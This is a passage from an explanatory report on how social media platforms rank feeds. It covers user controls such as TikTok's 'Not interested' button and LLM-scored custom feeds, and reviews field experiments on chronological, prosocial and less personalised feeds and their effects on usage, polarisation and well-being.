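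Pinterest, where users save images and links called Pins, has published an approach that needs no survey. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) adds to the ranking formula a prediction of whether users will return to a Pin after saving it. The prediction model was trained on about 6.6 billion examples from 27 days of activity. In a test on past data, the new ranking placed a Pin that the user saved among its top three recommendations 0.59% more often, and one that the user later revisited 0.65% more often. Returning to a saved recipe is better evidence that it was useful than opening the app the next day, because people rarely look up a recipe again out of habit. Douyin's formula also counts returns to saved videos. However, the signal covers only what people save, so it misses things they enjoy but rarely save, such as jokes.

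Pinterest has pressed other companies to follow it. Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals* reports that the company published a field guide to non-engagement signals and warned that relying too heavily on engagement can give users a bad experience. Pinterest developed the guide with the University of California, Berkeley, and the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit group of people who have worked on platform safety. Two Pinterest employees and two LinkedIn employees also helped write the workshop paper, which names wider use of surveys about individual posts and better measures of quality as the two most promising near-term steps.

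As explained in the previous section, answers given later are a better guide to how a whole evening on the feed went than answers given on the spot. Some platforms already collect later answers by asking users at the start of a session how the previous one went, but this misses anyone who was unhappy enough not to come back.

Platforms have also found overall satisfaction much harder to change than ratings of single posts. In 2018, Facebook rebuilt its feed around "meaningful social interactions", one of the largest changes it ever made. In a long-running test, this raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. Small changes to a ranking formula will usually have effects too small to detect in such a survey, even with very large samples. Companies therefore tend to rely on measures that change within two weeks, such as people's ratings of a single video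 seconds after it ends.

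## How much control users have over their own feeds

With surveys, the platform picks the question and decides what to do with the answer. Users can also give the feed instructions by pressing a button, blocking a word or typing a request. An instruction expresses a preference more clearly than a rating does, because the person giving it wants the feed to change and can check whether it did. But the platform still decides how strongly each instruction affects the ranking.

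### What each control changes

TikTok's *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) describes the app's main controls, and Meta's *User Control* lists those on Facebook, Instagram and Threads as of March 2026. YouTube and X offer several of the same kinds of controls.

| Control | Where it exists | What it does to the feed |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" or "Show less" | TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, YouTube, X | Lowers the ranking of similar posts |
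| Word filters | TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, X | Block posts that contain the word |
| Topic sliders | TikTok | Make broad topics more or less frequent |
| Typed topics | Instagram, Threads, Facebook | Promote or demote topics that the user names |
| Refresh | TikTok | Replaces the usual recommendations for a while |
| Deleting watch history | YouTube | Removes past viewing from the data behind recommendations |
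| 30-day snooze | Facebook, Instagram | Removes suggested posts from the main feed |
| Chronological feed | Facebook, Instagram, X | Shows posts from followed accounts, newest first |

Word filters are the strictest way to exclude a subject, because they block a post regardless of its ranking score. TikTok's version also uses AI to block synonyms. A filter can still miss a video whose caption avoids the word, or block one that the user would have enjoyed.

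Most of the other controls only change the ranking slightly. TikTok's sliders cover just over ten broad topics, such as travel and sports, and TikTok warns that they "won't eliminate any topics entirely". According to the Mozilla Foundation, the refresh doesn't delete any of the user's data from TikTok's servers, so old interests can return after a time.

The "Not interested" button works through the value formula. TikTok predicts how likely a user is to press it on each video, and every press gives the system another example to learn from. In the first section's example, the street argument scored 32.4 and the bicycle repair 22.4. Suppose pressing the button on one street argument raises the predicted chance of a press on the next one by 25 percentage points. If TikTok gives that prediction a weight of −10, the next argument loses 2.5 points and still plays first. If the weight is −50, it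 loses 12.5 points, falls to 19.9 and plays second. TikTok doesn't publish the weight, so users can't tell whether one press should be enough to change the order.

A press of a feedback button is also ambiguous. Meta's *The new AI-powered feature designed to improve Feed for everyone* (2022) gives the example of someone who clicks "Show less" on a cousin's post about a new convertible. That person may want fewer posts about cars or fewer posts from the cousin. Facebook had little data to tell which, since a person might use the button once a month but like or comment every day. Its engineers therefore trained a model on likes and shares first, then adjusted it using the button presses. They compared "Show more" only with "Show less", because counting every unrated post as a rejection would have produced very low predictions for many people. The resulting model applied to everyone, so a few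 people's instructions affected the feeds of others with similar histories.

Typed requests remove some of this ambiguity. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced Your Algorithm, a page where users see an AI-written summary of the interests Instagram has inferred and type in topics they want more or less of. It first covered only Reels, Instagram's short videos, but since June 2026 has also covered the main feed and the Explore page. Instagram now labels some posts with the interest that led to them, such as "From Running", so users can check how the system interpreted their requests. Search Engine Land points out that Instagram's list reflects each person's recent activity, whereas TikTok's sliders use the same categories for everyone.

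Meta has since extended the idea to Threads, its text-based network, and to Facebook. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* reports that Threads introduced a tool called Dear Algo in February 2026 and another called Your Algo in June. In October, Facebook began letting users add or remove interests through a chatbot, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*. These tools make it easier for users to ask for what they want, but Instagram's announcement gives no figure for how much a typed topic changes the ranking.

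### Testing TikTok's "Not interested" button

Kaplan and colleagues, at Northeastern University, tested how TikTok's mobile app responds when a user no longer wants to see a topic. Their main innovation was a way to copy accounts. The app reports to TikTok's servers which videos a user has watched or skipped. The team recorded those reports, altered them to appear to come from a new account, and resent them. This gave the new account the same viewing history without anyone having to watch videos on it.

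To check the method, the team made four copies of an account that had watched cooking videos and requested the next 200 videos for each. The copies got about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than accounts with no history. The researchers could therefore give identical accounts different instructions and attribute any later differences beyond chance variation to those instructions. Masood and colleagues' study of likes had no such comparison.

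The experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each topic. Every run had three phases of 200 videos per account.

In the first phase, an account searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through the For You feed, watching videos on the topic and skipping the rest. ChatGPT used captions, hashtags and similar information to classify videos as on or off topic. Its labels matched those of human raters about 94% to 96% of the time, although it missed roughly a fifth of cooking videos. The feed adapted quickly. In the reported results, 89 of 200 videos were on topic for the cooking account, 89 for the betting account and 76 for the fitness account. Accounts that skipped everything saw 17 videos about cooking, 3 about betting and 3 about fitness.

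In the second phase, copies of each account tried to get rid of the topic. Some skipped every video within two seconds. Others watched the videos on the topic and then pressed "Not interested". A preliminary test on cooking, with two accounts for each behaviour, shows how large the effect could be.

| Response to cooking videos | Share of the next 400 videos about cooking |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
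| Skipped them | 16% |
| Pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking.

In the third phase, half of the accounts kept rejecting the topic, and the other half went back to watching it. The team counted a "relapse" if an account that went back to watching saw significantly more of the topic than its twin that kept rejecting it.

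| Result | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" worked better than skipping | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 10 of 15 |
| Relapse after skipping | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 11 of 15 |
| Relapse after "Not interested" | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 15 |

The button may be more effective than the first row suggests. The accounts that used it had watched each video first, which TikTok normally treats as a sign of interest, so the button also had to overcome that signal. The relapse figures may be too low, because the team set a strict statistical threshold. If the account that kept rejecting the topic saw 10 such videos out of 200, its twin would have had to see about 25 for the team to count a relapse.

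Real users may still find the button disappointing. They have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video to find it, and few would press it on every unwanted video for 200 videos in a row, as the test accounts did. Someone who still sees a few videos about dieting each day may reasonably say that the button doesn't work, even if they used to see many more. The test accounts never took up a new interest, though. A real user who starts watching pottery videos gives TikTok something to replace the fitness videos with, so those might disappear faster. Kaplan and colleagues accept that their results can't show how well the controls work for real people, and TikTok may have changed its system since.

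### When an unwanted topic comes back

The word "relapse" suggests that TikTok did something wrong, which seems unfair when the account had only skipped videos. Someone who skips cooking videos for an evening may not be hungry, and hasn't asked TikTok to stop showing them. If they later watch every cooking video that appears, TikTok would be ignoring good evidence if it kept withholding them.

Bringing a topic back after a user has pressed "Not interested" is harder to defend. The user never withdrew the request, yet in a third of the runs TikTok brought the topic back within 200 videos, which someone could watch in about an hour. The best defence is that the button doesn't let people say how long the request should last, and that watching the topic again is some evidence that they have changed their mind.

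In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, though, the reflective self may have pressed the button while the impulsive self keeps watching. A man trying to stop gambling might reject betting videos on Monday, then watch one on Friday because it appeared in his feed. The test accounts had no wishes, so the audit can't show which interpretation is right more often.

The harm a mistake does depends on the topic. Someone shown an unwanted betting tip could lose their rent money, while an unwanted recipe only wastes a few seconds. Betting came back less often than the other topics, which is mildly encouraging. TikTok's guidelines restrict gambling content, and this may have contributed, but five runs per topic are too few to establish the difference or its cause.

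When a user starts watching a topic they had rejected, TikTok could reduce the guesswork by asking whether they want it back and offering to keep it out permanently. This would be a simple version of Ashton and Franklin's proposal to learn people's preferences about their own preferences. Word filters already come close to a permanent block, because they stay in force until the user removes them.

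### Feeds that follow a written goal

A word filter can't carry out a request for "fewer posts designed to make me angry", because such posts share no particular words. A language model can read each post alongside the request and score how well they match. The feed can then use that score in a value formula, much as it uses a predicted like. Researchers have built several systems that work this way and tested them on people's own feeds.

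*BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) lets people describe a whole feed in their own words. Bonsai runs on Bluesky, a social network that allows outside software to supply feeds. A language model turns the user's description into a list of sources and a set of preferences, which the user can edit. Bonsai then collects recent posts from those sources, and the model scores each from 0 to 10. Posts the user strongly prefers get 8 to 10, posts they want less often get 1 or 2, and Bonsai removes any that score 0. It ranks the rest by relevance, recency and popularity, and the user chooses how much each matters.

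Fifteen people used Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. They asked for things that ordinary controls handle badly, such as researchers' work without their political posts. One participant had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky and still saw politics, but found that Bonsai could separate political posts from the rest. Another was glad they could like a post without worrying that it would change their feed. Cen and colleagues found the opposite behaviour on their music player, where people used likes to teach the algorithm.

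Seven annotators judged 60 posts each against the users' instructions and found 70% relevant, 16% irrelevant and 7% that Bonsai should have excluded. Bonsai could not fulfil some requests. One participant asked for posts from people nearby, but Bonsai had no location data. It still returned results, which the participant found overwhelming. Because users can type any request into a text box, they need to know which ones the feed can act on.

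Participants also found it difficult to put their wishes into words. One struggled to describe their sense of humour. Another felt uneasy about writing down which news they wanted, even though they knew their ordinary feed was an echo chamber too. Several wanted to point to examples of posts they liked, which suggests that written instructions work best when combined with behaviour.

Four of the 15 participants put a lot of work into their feeds and thought it was worthwhile. Five were content with their first attempt and changed little. The other six were disappointed by their first feed, and either stopped using it or built another. All but one were academics, and all had volunteered to try a new feed builder on a network that attracts people who want more control, so most TikTok users would probably have less patience with this.

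Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, spared users the writing by offering a menu. Alexandria is a browser extension for X that lets people promote or demote 78 values, such as wisdom, cheerfulness and tolerance. The team started with 145 values from six published lists, dropped those that a single post couldn't express, and merged those that usually appeared together. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses a value, from 0 for not at all to 2 for strongly, and users set weights between −1 and 1:

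score = sum of (user's weight × strength of the value in the post)

Suppose a user gives wisdom a weight of 1, cheerfulness 0.5 and spam −1.

| Post | Wisdom | Cheerfulness | Spam | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor explains a new vaccine | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A friend's joke | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The same joke, reposted by a bot | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

This has the same form as the platforms' value formula, except that the user sets the weights.

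Twelve people tried Alexandria during interviews, first with one of the six lists and then with the full library, and ten preferred the full library. Several said they had felt powerless over their ordinary feeds, and that pressing "Not interested" had no lasting effect. In a larger experiment, 257 people used the extension for ten minutes, 44 of them with all 78 values. Those 44 adjusted an average of 49% of the values, or about 38 each. They tended to promote cheerfulness, usefulness and quality, and to demote spam. Fewer than half of them used each of 61.5% of the values, so a short menu would have left out things that mattered to some people. The experiment compared large menus with small ones, but did not test whether people would keep using the extension or prefer its feed to X's after a month.

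In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) asked whether people can see any difference when a feed follows their values. They used 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including caring, achievement, tradition and pleasure. A language model scored how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6, and the system combined the scores in a weighted sum like Alexandria's.

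In the first study, 141 people completed a questionnaire about their values. They then saw pairs of unlabelled feeds made from posts that X had recommended to them. In each pair, one feed kept X's order and the other was ranked by a value they held strongly. Asked which feed contained more of that value, they were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised feeds that promoted caring 90% of the time, but did no better than chance with feeds that promoted avoiding upsetting others.

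In the second study, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and then had to pick out the feed that followed their settings. They were right 63.4% of the time, which is what would happen if they recognised their feed in about 27% of trials and guessed in the rest. Those who moved one slider were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more. More controls let people express more, but also made it harder for them to tell whether the feed matched their settings. Some who could use all 19 sliders complained of too many options, while some with a limit found it hard to choose.

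When 47 people could use every slider to arrange their own feeds, the order of posts had almost no relation to X's order. The average correlation was 0.06, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. The correlation alone does not support this, because a random shuffle would also have a correlation near zero with X's order. The content of the feeds is better evidence, since X's ranking most strongly featured pleasure and novelty, while the feeds people designed gave the largest boost to values concerned with the welfare of others.

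People also chose these values just after answering 57 questions about their values, when the subject was fresh in their minds. The study measured whether they could recognise the resulting feed and how much effort the sliders took, but not whether they enjoyed the feed more. As with the high-minded feeds in Kim and colleagues' interviews, people might design a feed full of caring and equality but still choose to use TikTok.

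Alexandria and the value sliders also share a limitation with Meta's final-stage survey adjustments, because they could only reorder posts that X's algorithm had already selected, about 70 at a time in Alexandria's case. Bonsai avoids this by collecting its own posts, but few platforms let outsiders do that. A platform could build such scoring into its own system, though speed and cost would matter. Alexandria took five to ten seconds to prepare a batch, which is too long for someone swiping through short videos. TikTok could score each video once, when a creator uploads it, and reuse the scores for every user. That would work for a fixed list of values, but not for every new request a user types.

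### Why controls reach so few people

Most feeds receive few explicit instructions from their users. Facebook's "Show more" and "Show less" buttons produced a few orders of magnitude less data than likes and comments. TikTok reported in 2025 that people had used its filters on more than 200 million words. If that figure counts the words people entered, at most about one in five of TikTok's more than one billion users can have filtered anything, and the true share is probably much smaller because many people block several words.

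People who don't use feed controls may still be unhappy with their feeds. They may not know that the controls exist, or may have tried one and seen no change. Kaplan and colleagues note that TikTok tells people in its documentation that the best way to shape the feed is "to simply use and enjoy the app". The Bonsai study suggests that effort is also an obstacle, since even volunteers often decided that further editing wasn't worth their time.

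The default feed therefore matters more than the settings for most people. Slachmuijlder, in *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*, argues that platforms should check in with users, even once a month, instead of waiting for them to find the right menu. A monthly question about what to see more or less of would reach people who never open their settings, and would take less effort than adjusting 19 sliders. Some laws now require platforms to offer users choices about their feeds.

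A platform can also offer a control but let it have little effect on the feed. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found in its conversations with platform designers and managers that companies often tie employees' performance reviews and incentives to engagement. A team that made "Not interested" much stronger could therefore be penalised if people watched less as a result. Companies have more reason to act on requests for more of something. Ammon News describes customisable feeds as a way for companies to increase engagement by showing people what they are most likely to consume.

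This may explain why the new tools are mostly about topics. Someone can ask Instagram for more running and less celebrity gossip, which will help if the feed has misjudged their interests. But the system can still choose the running videos that are hardest to stop watching. TikTok's topic sliders don't let people reduce the weight on watch time, or ask for videos they will be glad the next day to have seen. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, such controls could raise the value of each video without reducing its moreishness (how strongly it tempts people to continue). Both companies have separate tools for that problem, such as Meta's daily time reminders and the meditation exercise that interrupts TikTok at night, but those affect when people stop, not what the feed selects.

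Teenagers have the same difficulties and often less control over their feeds. In a blog post for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, the doctoral student Cameron Moy compared the controls on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook, the five platforms most popular with American teenagers. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *"Levers of Control" Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*, Moy identified nine common types of control and found that they vary widely between platforms and are quite limited. Moy also found that outsiders know little about how platforms label content or how the tools change what people see. For example, if TikTok labels a dieting video "fitness", turning down the "food" slider may not make a teenager any less likely to see it.

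Parents hold some of the controls on teenagers' accounts. *Control your scroll*, a guide from the New Zealand online safety organisation Netsafe, explains that TikTok's Family Pairing lets parents limit how long a teenager spends on the app and what they can see. *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that TikTok announced further parental controls in November 2026. These controls may protect teenagers from harm, but they follow the parent's wishes. A 15-year-old who wants fewer videos about dieting still has to use the "Not interested" button.

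## What happens when a feed stops maximising engagement

Most of the controls in the previous section leave the platform's value formula in place. Researchers have also run field experiments in which the formula had less influence, or none, over what people saw. Some switched personalisation off. Others took the posts a platform had already picked and changed the selection, usually to reduce political hostility. These experiments give some idea of whether users end up better off and how much usage a platform would lose, which matters to any company that sells advertising.

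### Switching personalisation off

European law requires TikTok to offer a feed that doesn't depend on the user's past behaviour. Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025), in *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction*, ran a two-week experiment with 612 TikTok users in the EU, some of whom turned personalisation off. Turning it off significantly reduced problematic use (broadly, use that people struggle to control) and made the app seem less responsive to users' tastes. It didn't measurably change their mental health or their hostility towards political opponents.

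A trial of this size could easily have missed a change in mental health. If its two groups were the same size, it had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations, or somewhat less if the analysis adjusted for how people felt beforehand. Even quitting a platform can have a smaller effect. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) cites an American experiment in which deactivating Facebook for four weeks improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations.

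Some participants may also have left before the end. SIPS's *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a conference abstract written during the experiment, reports 700 participants. If those who hated the impersonal feed were the most likely to leave, the results would look better than they should.

*For you vs. for everyone* (2025) followed 88 TikTok users through an ordinary week and then a week with a less personalised feed, measuring their usage from screenshots. In the second week they opened TikTok less often, spent less time on it and regulated their use better, but enjoyed it less. Everyone went through the two weeks in the same order, so an exam or a holiday in one of them could have affected the results.

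People who enjoy a feed less but control their use of it better could be better or worse off overall, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model of reflective and impulsive selves shows. Suppose, as before, that the reflective self wants five videos on average and that the alternative to each video is worth 1. Switching personalisation off makes videos less moreish, but also less valuable, because they no longer suit the user's tastes.

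| Feed | Value of each video | Moreishness | Expected videos watched | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 2 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Impersonal, a little duller | 1.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Impersonal, much duller | 1.3 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 |

With these invented numbers, viewing falls by a third in both cases, but the user is better off in one and worse off in the other. We therefore can't tell from a fall in usage whether users have benefited.

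*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* describes a trial that gave people incentives to turn off personalisation on Douyin, or to stop using the app, for four weeks. After the trial ended, those who had turned personalisation off still used Douyin significantly less than the control group. They also reported working or studying more efficiently, and thought worse of Douyin. Those who had stopped using the app showed no significant change in their later use, and reported worse mental health. Cognitive ability and the polarisation of opinions did not change in either group.

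Oddly, a month of dull Douyin reduced later use, but a month without Douyin did not. People who kept opening the app may have got used to finding little there, while those who stayed away remembered it as it had been. This seems likelier than the recommendations having become worse while people's accounts were idle, because the accounts of those who abstained were idle too.

The finding about mental health needs more caution. *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022) appears to be the registration for this trial, and it planned for about 75 people in each group. With groups that small, a study is likely to detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more, and the differences it does detect are often exaggerated. Participants also removed personalisation by logging out, so some of the fall in use might have come from losing access to their accounts.

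A larger trial, which Gao (2025) registered in *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)*, began in December 2024 with 250 people planned per group. In *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, Gao, Gao and colleagues also planned to ask participants whether they were willing to turn personalisation off. The answers would be a more direct sign of which feed people prefer than time spent on each.

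### Newest first

During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Scimex, a science news service, reported that this substantially reduced the time participants spent on the platforms. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, estimate that such drastic changes reduce usage and engagement by roughly 20% to 50%, but that range includes an experiment in which people deactivated Facebook.

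Users' political attitudes barely changed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects on polarisation and other political attitudes as null. Another of the 2020 tests removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. This cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, according to Scimex, but participants knew less about the news afterwards, and their polarisation did not change significantly.

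The chronological tests show roughly what a company risks by giving up ranking. They are a poor guide to what would happen if it ranked for a better purpose, because a chronological feed isn't based on what people want. It puts a close friend's post about their wedding below an acquaintance's more recent post about lunch. It would work even less well on TikTok, where users don't need to follow anyone, and someone who follows three accounts would soon run out of videos.

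### Five feeds with other goals

Stray and colleagues tested feeds that still ranked posts, but with a different aim. They held a competition for researchers to design "prosocial" ranking systems, meaning ones intended to improve relations between people, then chose three entries and added two systems of their own. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the first 30 to 50 posts from Facebook, Reddit or X and sent them to a server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the user saw them. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 American election, with 9,386 people in the final sample. The control group also had the extension, but it did not change their feeds.

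The main target was affective polarisation, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party's supporters than towards the other's.

| Ranking system | What it did to the feed | Change in polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
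| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals took conservative positions, or the reverse | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that an AI model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources with varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five systems, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. This means a random person with an altered feed would be less polarised than a random person without one about 50.8% of the time. Stray and colleagues also describe the change as reversing around two and a half years of rising polarisation in the United States. That comparison makes the effect sound larger mostly because polarisation rises slowly, at about 0.6 points a year on a 100-point scale. Some of the fall came from people feeling less warmly towards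 their own side.

The fall in polarisation might be a fluke. The team had committed in advance to examining ten outcomes, and if those were independent, chance alone would push at least one past the usual threshold for significance about 40% of the time. The fall met that threshold but not the stricter one that some other results met. Still, the estimates for all five systems showed a fall, and researchers had designed four of the five specifically to reduce polarisation, so the effect is probably real, though very small.

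The systems did less for the users themselves. People with altered feeds reported slightly worse recent experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, and the statistical evidence for this was stronger than for the fall in polarisation. The worse experiences came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Users' well-being did not change, and even Add News did not increase people's knowledge of the news. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarisation without significantly worsening users' experience, so it looks the most promising of the five, though the experiment was too small to distinguish between them reliably.

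The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives two explanations for the worse experiences. The team did no user testing before the launch, and more news about the other side may be "a downer". Ordinary product work could fix the first problem, but the second would be a conflict between what is good for society and what people enjoy.

The changes in usage were tiny. On average, people spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Diverse Approval, however, reduced time spent on X. The team doesn't know why the platforms differed. If X's own ranking had already maximised time spent, reordering the feed should not have increased it, so Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can't assume every change that benefits society will reduce engagement. But a user who spends longer on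 X and has a slightly worse experience there is not obviously better off.

### Fewer hostile posts

The challenge built on an experiment by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. A later version of the paper appeared in *Science* in 2025. The experiment used a similar extension, but ran only on X and had a narrower target, hostile political posts. An AI model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties, and counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Before the experiment changed their feeds, about 11% of the posts participants saw were hostile.

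The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024 and included 1,256 people. Everyone's feed stayed as it was for the first three days. For the next seven, one treatment group had hostile posts moved far down their feeds, and another had extra hostile posts added from other participants' feeds. Each treatment group had its own control group.

| Outcome, compared with the control group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
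|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while scrolling (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Share of posts liked | 4.15%, against 4.96% | 5.46%, against 4.48% |
| Share of posts reshared | 0.46%, against 0.74% | 1.07%, against 0.52% |

In the first three rows, reversing the treatment produced nearly equal and opposite effects, which would be unlikely if the results were a fluke. Most participants also said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't answering to please the researchers. People felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but in the survey at the end they reported no significant difference in their emotions over the week.

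None of the differences in likes and reshares was statistically significant, which Piccardi and colleagues take as evidence that a platform would lose little. But the rate of likes fell 16% and reshares fell 38% when hostile posts were moved down, and both rose when hostile posts were added. An experiment with a few hundred people per group can't rule out losses that would alarm a company running A/B tests on millions. Stray and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment that found causal evidence that toxic content attracts engagement.

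### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that hiding toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit increased users' symptoms of anxiety and depression. They followed 664 people over six weeks and used a browser extension to filter the feeds of one group. In that group, symptoms rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points.

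The researchers checked whether hiding any posts at all would upset people. For one control group, the extension hid a similar proportion of posts at random, and this had no detectable effect on mental health. The deterioration persisted in a follow-up survey twelve weeks after the start.

Loneliness seems to be part of the explanation, since it rose by 0.34 standard deviations. A friend's furious argument about the local school is unpleasant to read, but someone who never sees it loses touch with what their friends care about. The harm was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary accounts and fewer from big creators and organisations. It was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where conversations form around topics more than around friends. Most of the hidden political posts with a clear affiliation came from the user's own side. That fits the Twitter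 audit, in which choosing posts by people's stated preferences removed attacks on their own side but left most attacks on the other.

The filter was also broad. It hid every post whose score predicted that more than 33% of people would call it toxic, so it removed some posts that most readers would have considered acceptable. A filter that caught only the worst abuse might have different effects.

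An effect this large from such a small trial needs to be replicated. It is larger than the benefit of deactivating Facebook that the same paper cites. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which demoted toxic posts for some users, found no effect on well-being. The two results may not conflict, because the challenge moved toxic posts down the feed instead of hiding them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them, so that people could follow their friends' arguments without having to read every insult.

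### A feed researchers could build themselves

Bluesky lets outsiders supply feeds, so researchers can control the whole ranking instead of rearranging posts the platform has selected. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports an eight-week experiment with 2,000 American partisans in late 2024. One group got a feed ranked by predicted engagement, one got a chronological feed, and one got a feed that held back toxic posts and very prolific posters and promoted constructive posts.

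The engagement feed contained 13% to 17% more toxic content than the chronological feed and, after the election, up to 79% more moral outrage. It also left people with a less accurate idea of what others considered acceptable in political discussion. The constructive feed made those beliefs more accurate but did not significantly reduce hostility between the parties.

After the election, people with the engagement feed enjoyed Bluesky less overall. People with the constructive feed enjoyed it as much as before or more, even though they rated the individual posts as slightly less enjoyable. A platform that surveyed users only about single posts might have chosen the wrong feed. However, the participants were politically committed people on a small network during an election, and they may have tired of outrage faster than TikTok users tire of gossip or pranks.

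### A better society and a better feed for the user

The designers of the ranking systems in these experiments chose what the systems would aim for. Reducing hostility between parties is a benefit by the broadest of the three standards in the first section, but a user might not share that goal. Someone who enjoys watching their own side win arguments could reasonably feel that Diverse Approval had made their feed worse, and they would be right by the narrower standards.

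The slightly worse experiences in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are weak evidence against feeds that optimise for what each user wants. They show that a feed can do a little good for society while being a little less pleasant to use. Survey-trained ranking comes closer to following users' own wishes. Usage mostly rose slightly in tests of it, but the tests whose length the companies disclosed lasted only a week or two. None of these studies ran the most useful experiment, which would rank each person's feed by what they say they want for six months and then ask whether they were glad of the time they had spent.

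### When the algorithm learns from the intervention

A platform can also try to help users by changing a few of the videos they see and leaving the value formula alone. Luo and colleagues studied one such attempt on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which had more than 400 million daily users. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform promoted short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers it was late and they should go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a small bonus to these videos' ranking scores for a randomly chosen tenth of users. The bonus stopped for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

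The researchers compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. Late-night use in the treatment group rose by 14.75%, and total use by 2.18%. These averages cover the whole treatment group, although only about 18% of it saw a reminder. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign, while the effect on total use lasted about six weeks.

Luo and colleagues argue that the reminders acted as a kind of exploration. The system had been showing some users few celebrity videos, so it had little evidence that they liked them. When the campaign showed these users a celebrity and they watched, the system adjusted its recommendations. In the following weeks it recommended more games, anime and sports, which appealed to similar viewers, and less about books and current affairs. The shifts were only about 1% to 4%.

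Because the platform assigned users at random, the campaign almost certainly caused the rise in use. The explanation is less certain, because it would mean that a single clip nearly doubled late-night viewing among the people who saw it because of the campaign, which would be a surprisingly large effect. People who stay up later may also watch more games anyway, in which case the feed would partly have been responding to their behaviour.

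The campaign was meant to send these users to bed, but in one sense it gave them a feed that suited them better between one and five in the morning. The value formula still rewarded watching, so the system used what it had learned to keep them watching. If the platform had wanted people to sleep, it would have needed to change what the formula rewarded during those hours, or at least to keep checking the results after the campaign ended.

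### What a browser extension can't change

Most of the re-ranking experiments used browser extensions because these let researchers alter feeds without a platform's permission. But the extensions work in desktop browsers, and people mostly use social media on their phones, where participants might still have seen the usual feed. The measured benefits are therefore probably too small. The usage figures are also less certain, because participants who spent less time on social media on their computers may have spent more on their phones. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues checked for this shift in their experiment and found none. The limitation is worse for TikTok, because people mainly use its app and none of these extensions altered its feed.

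People who install and keep a research extension are also unusual. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 17,095 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for a week and answered a survey, and the final survey received 3,739 responses. The team found no sign that people with altered feeds dropped out at a different rate from the control group, so the comparison is probably fair, but the results may not apply to people who would never have signed up.

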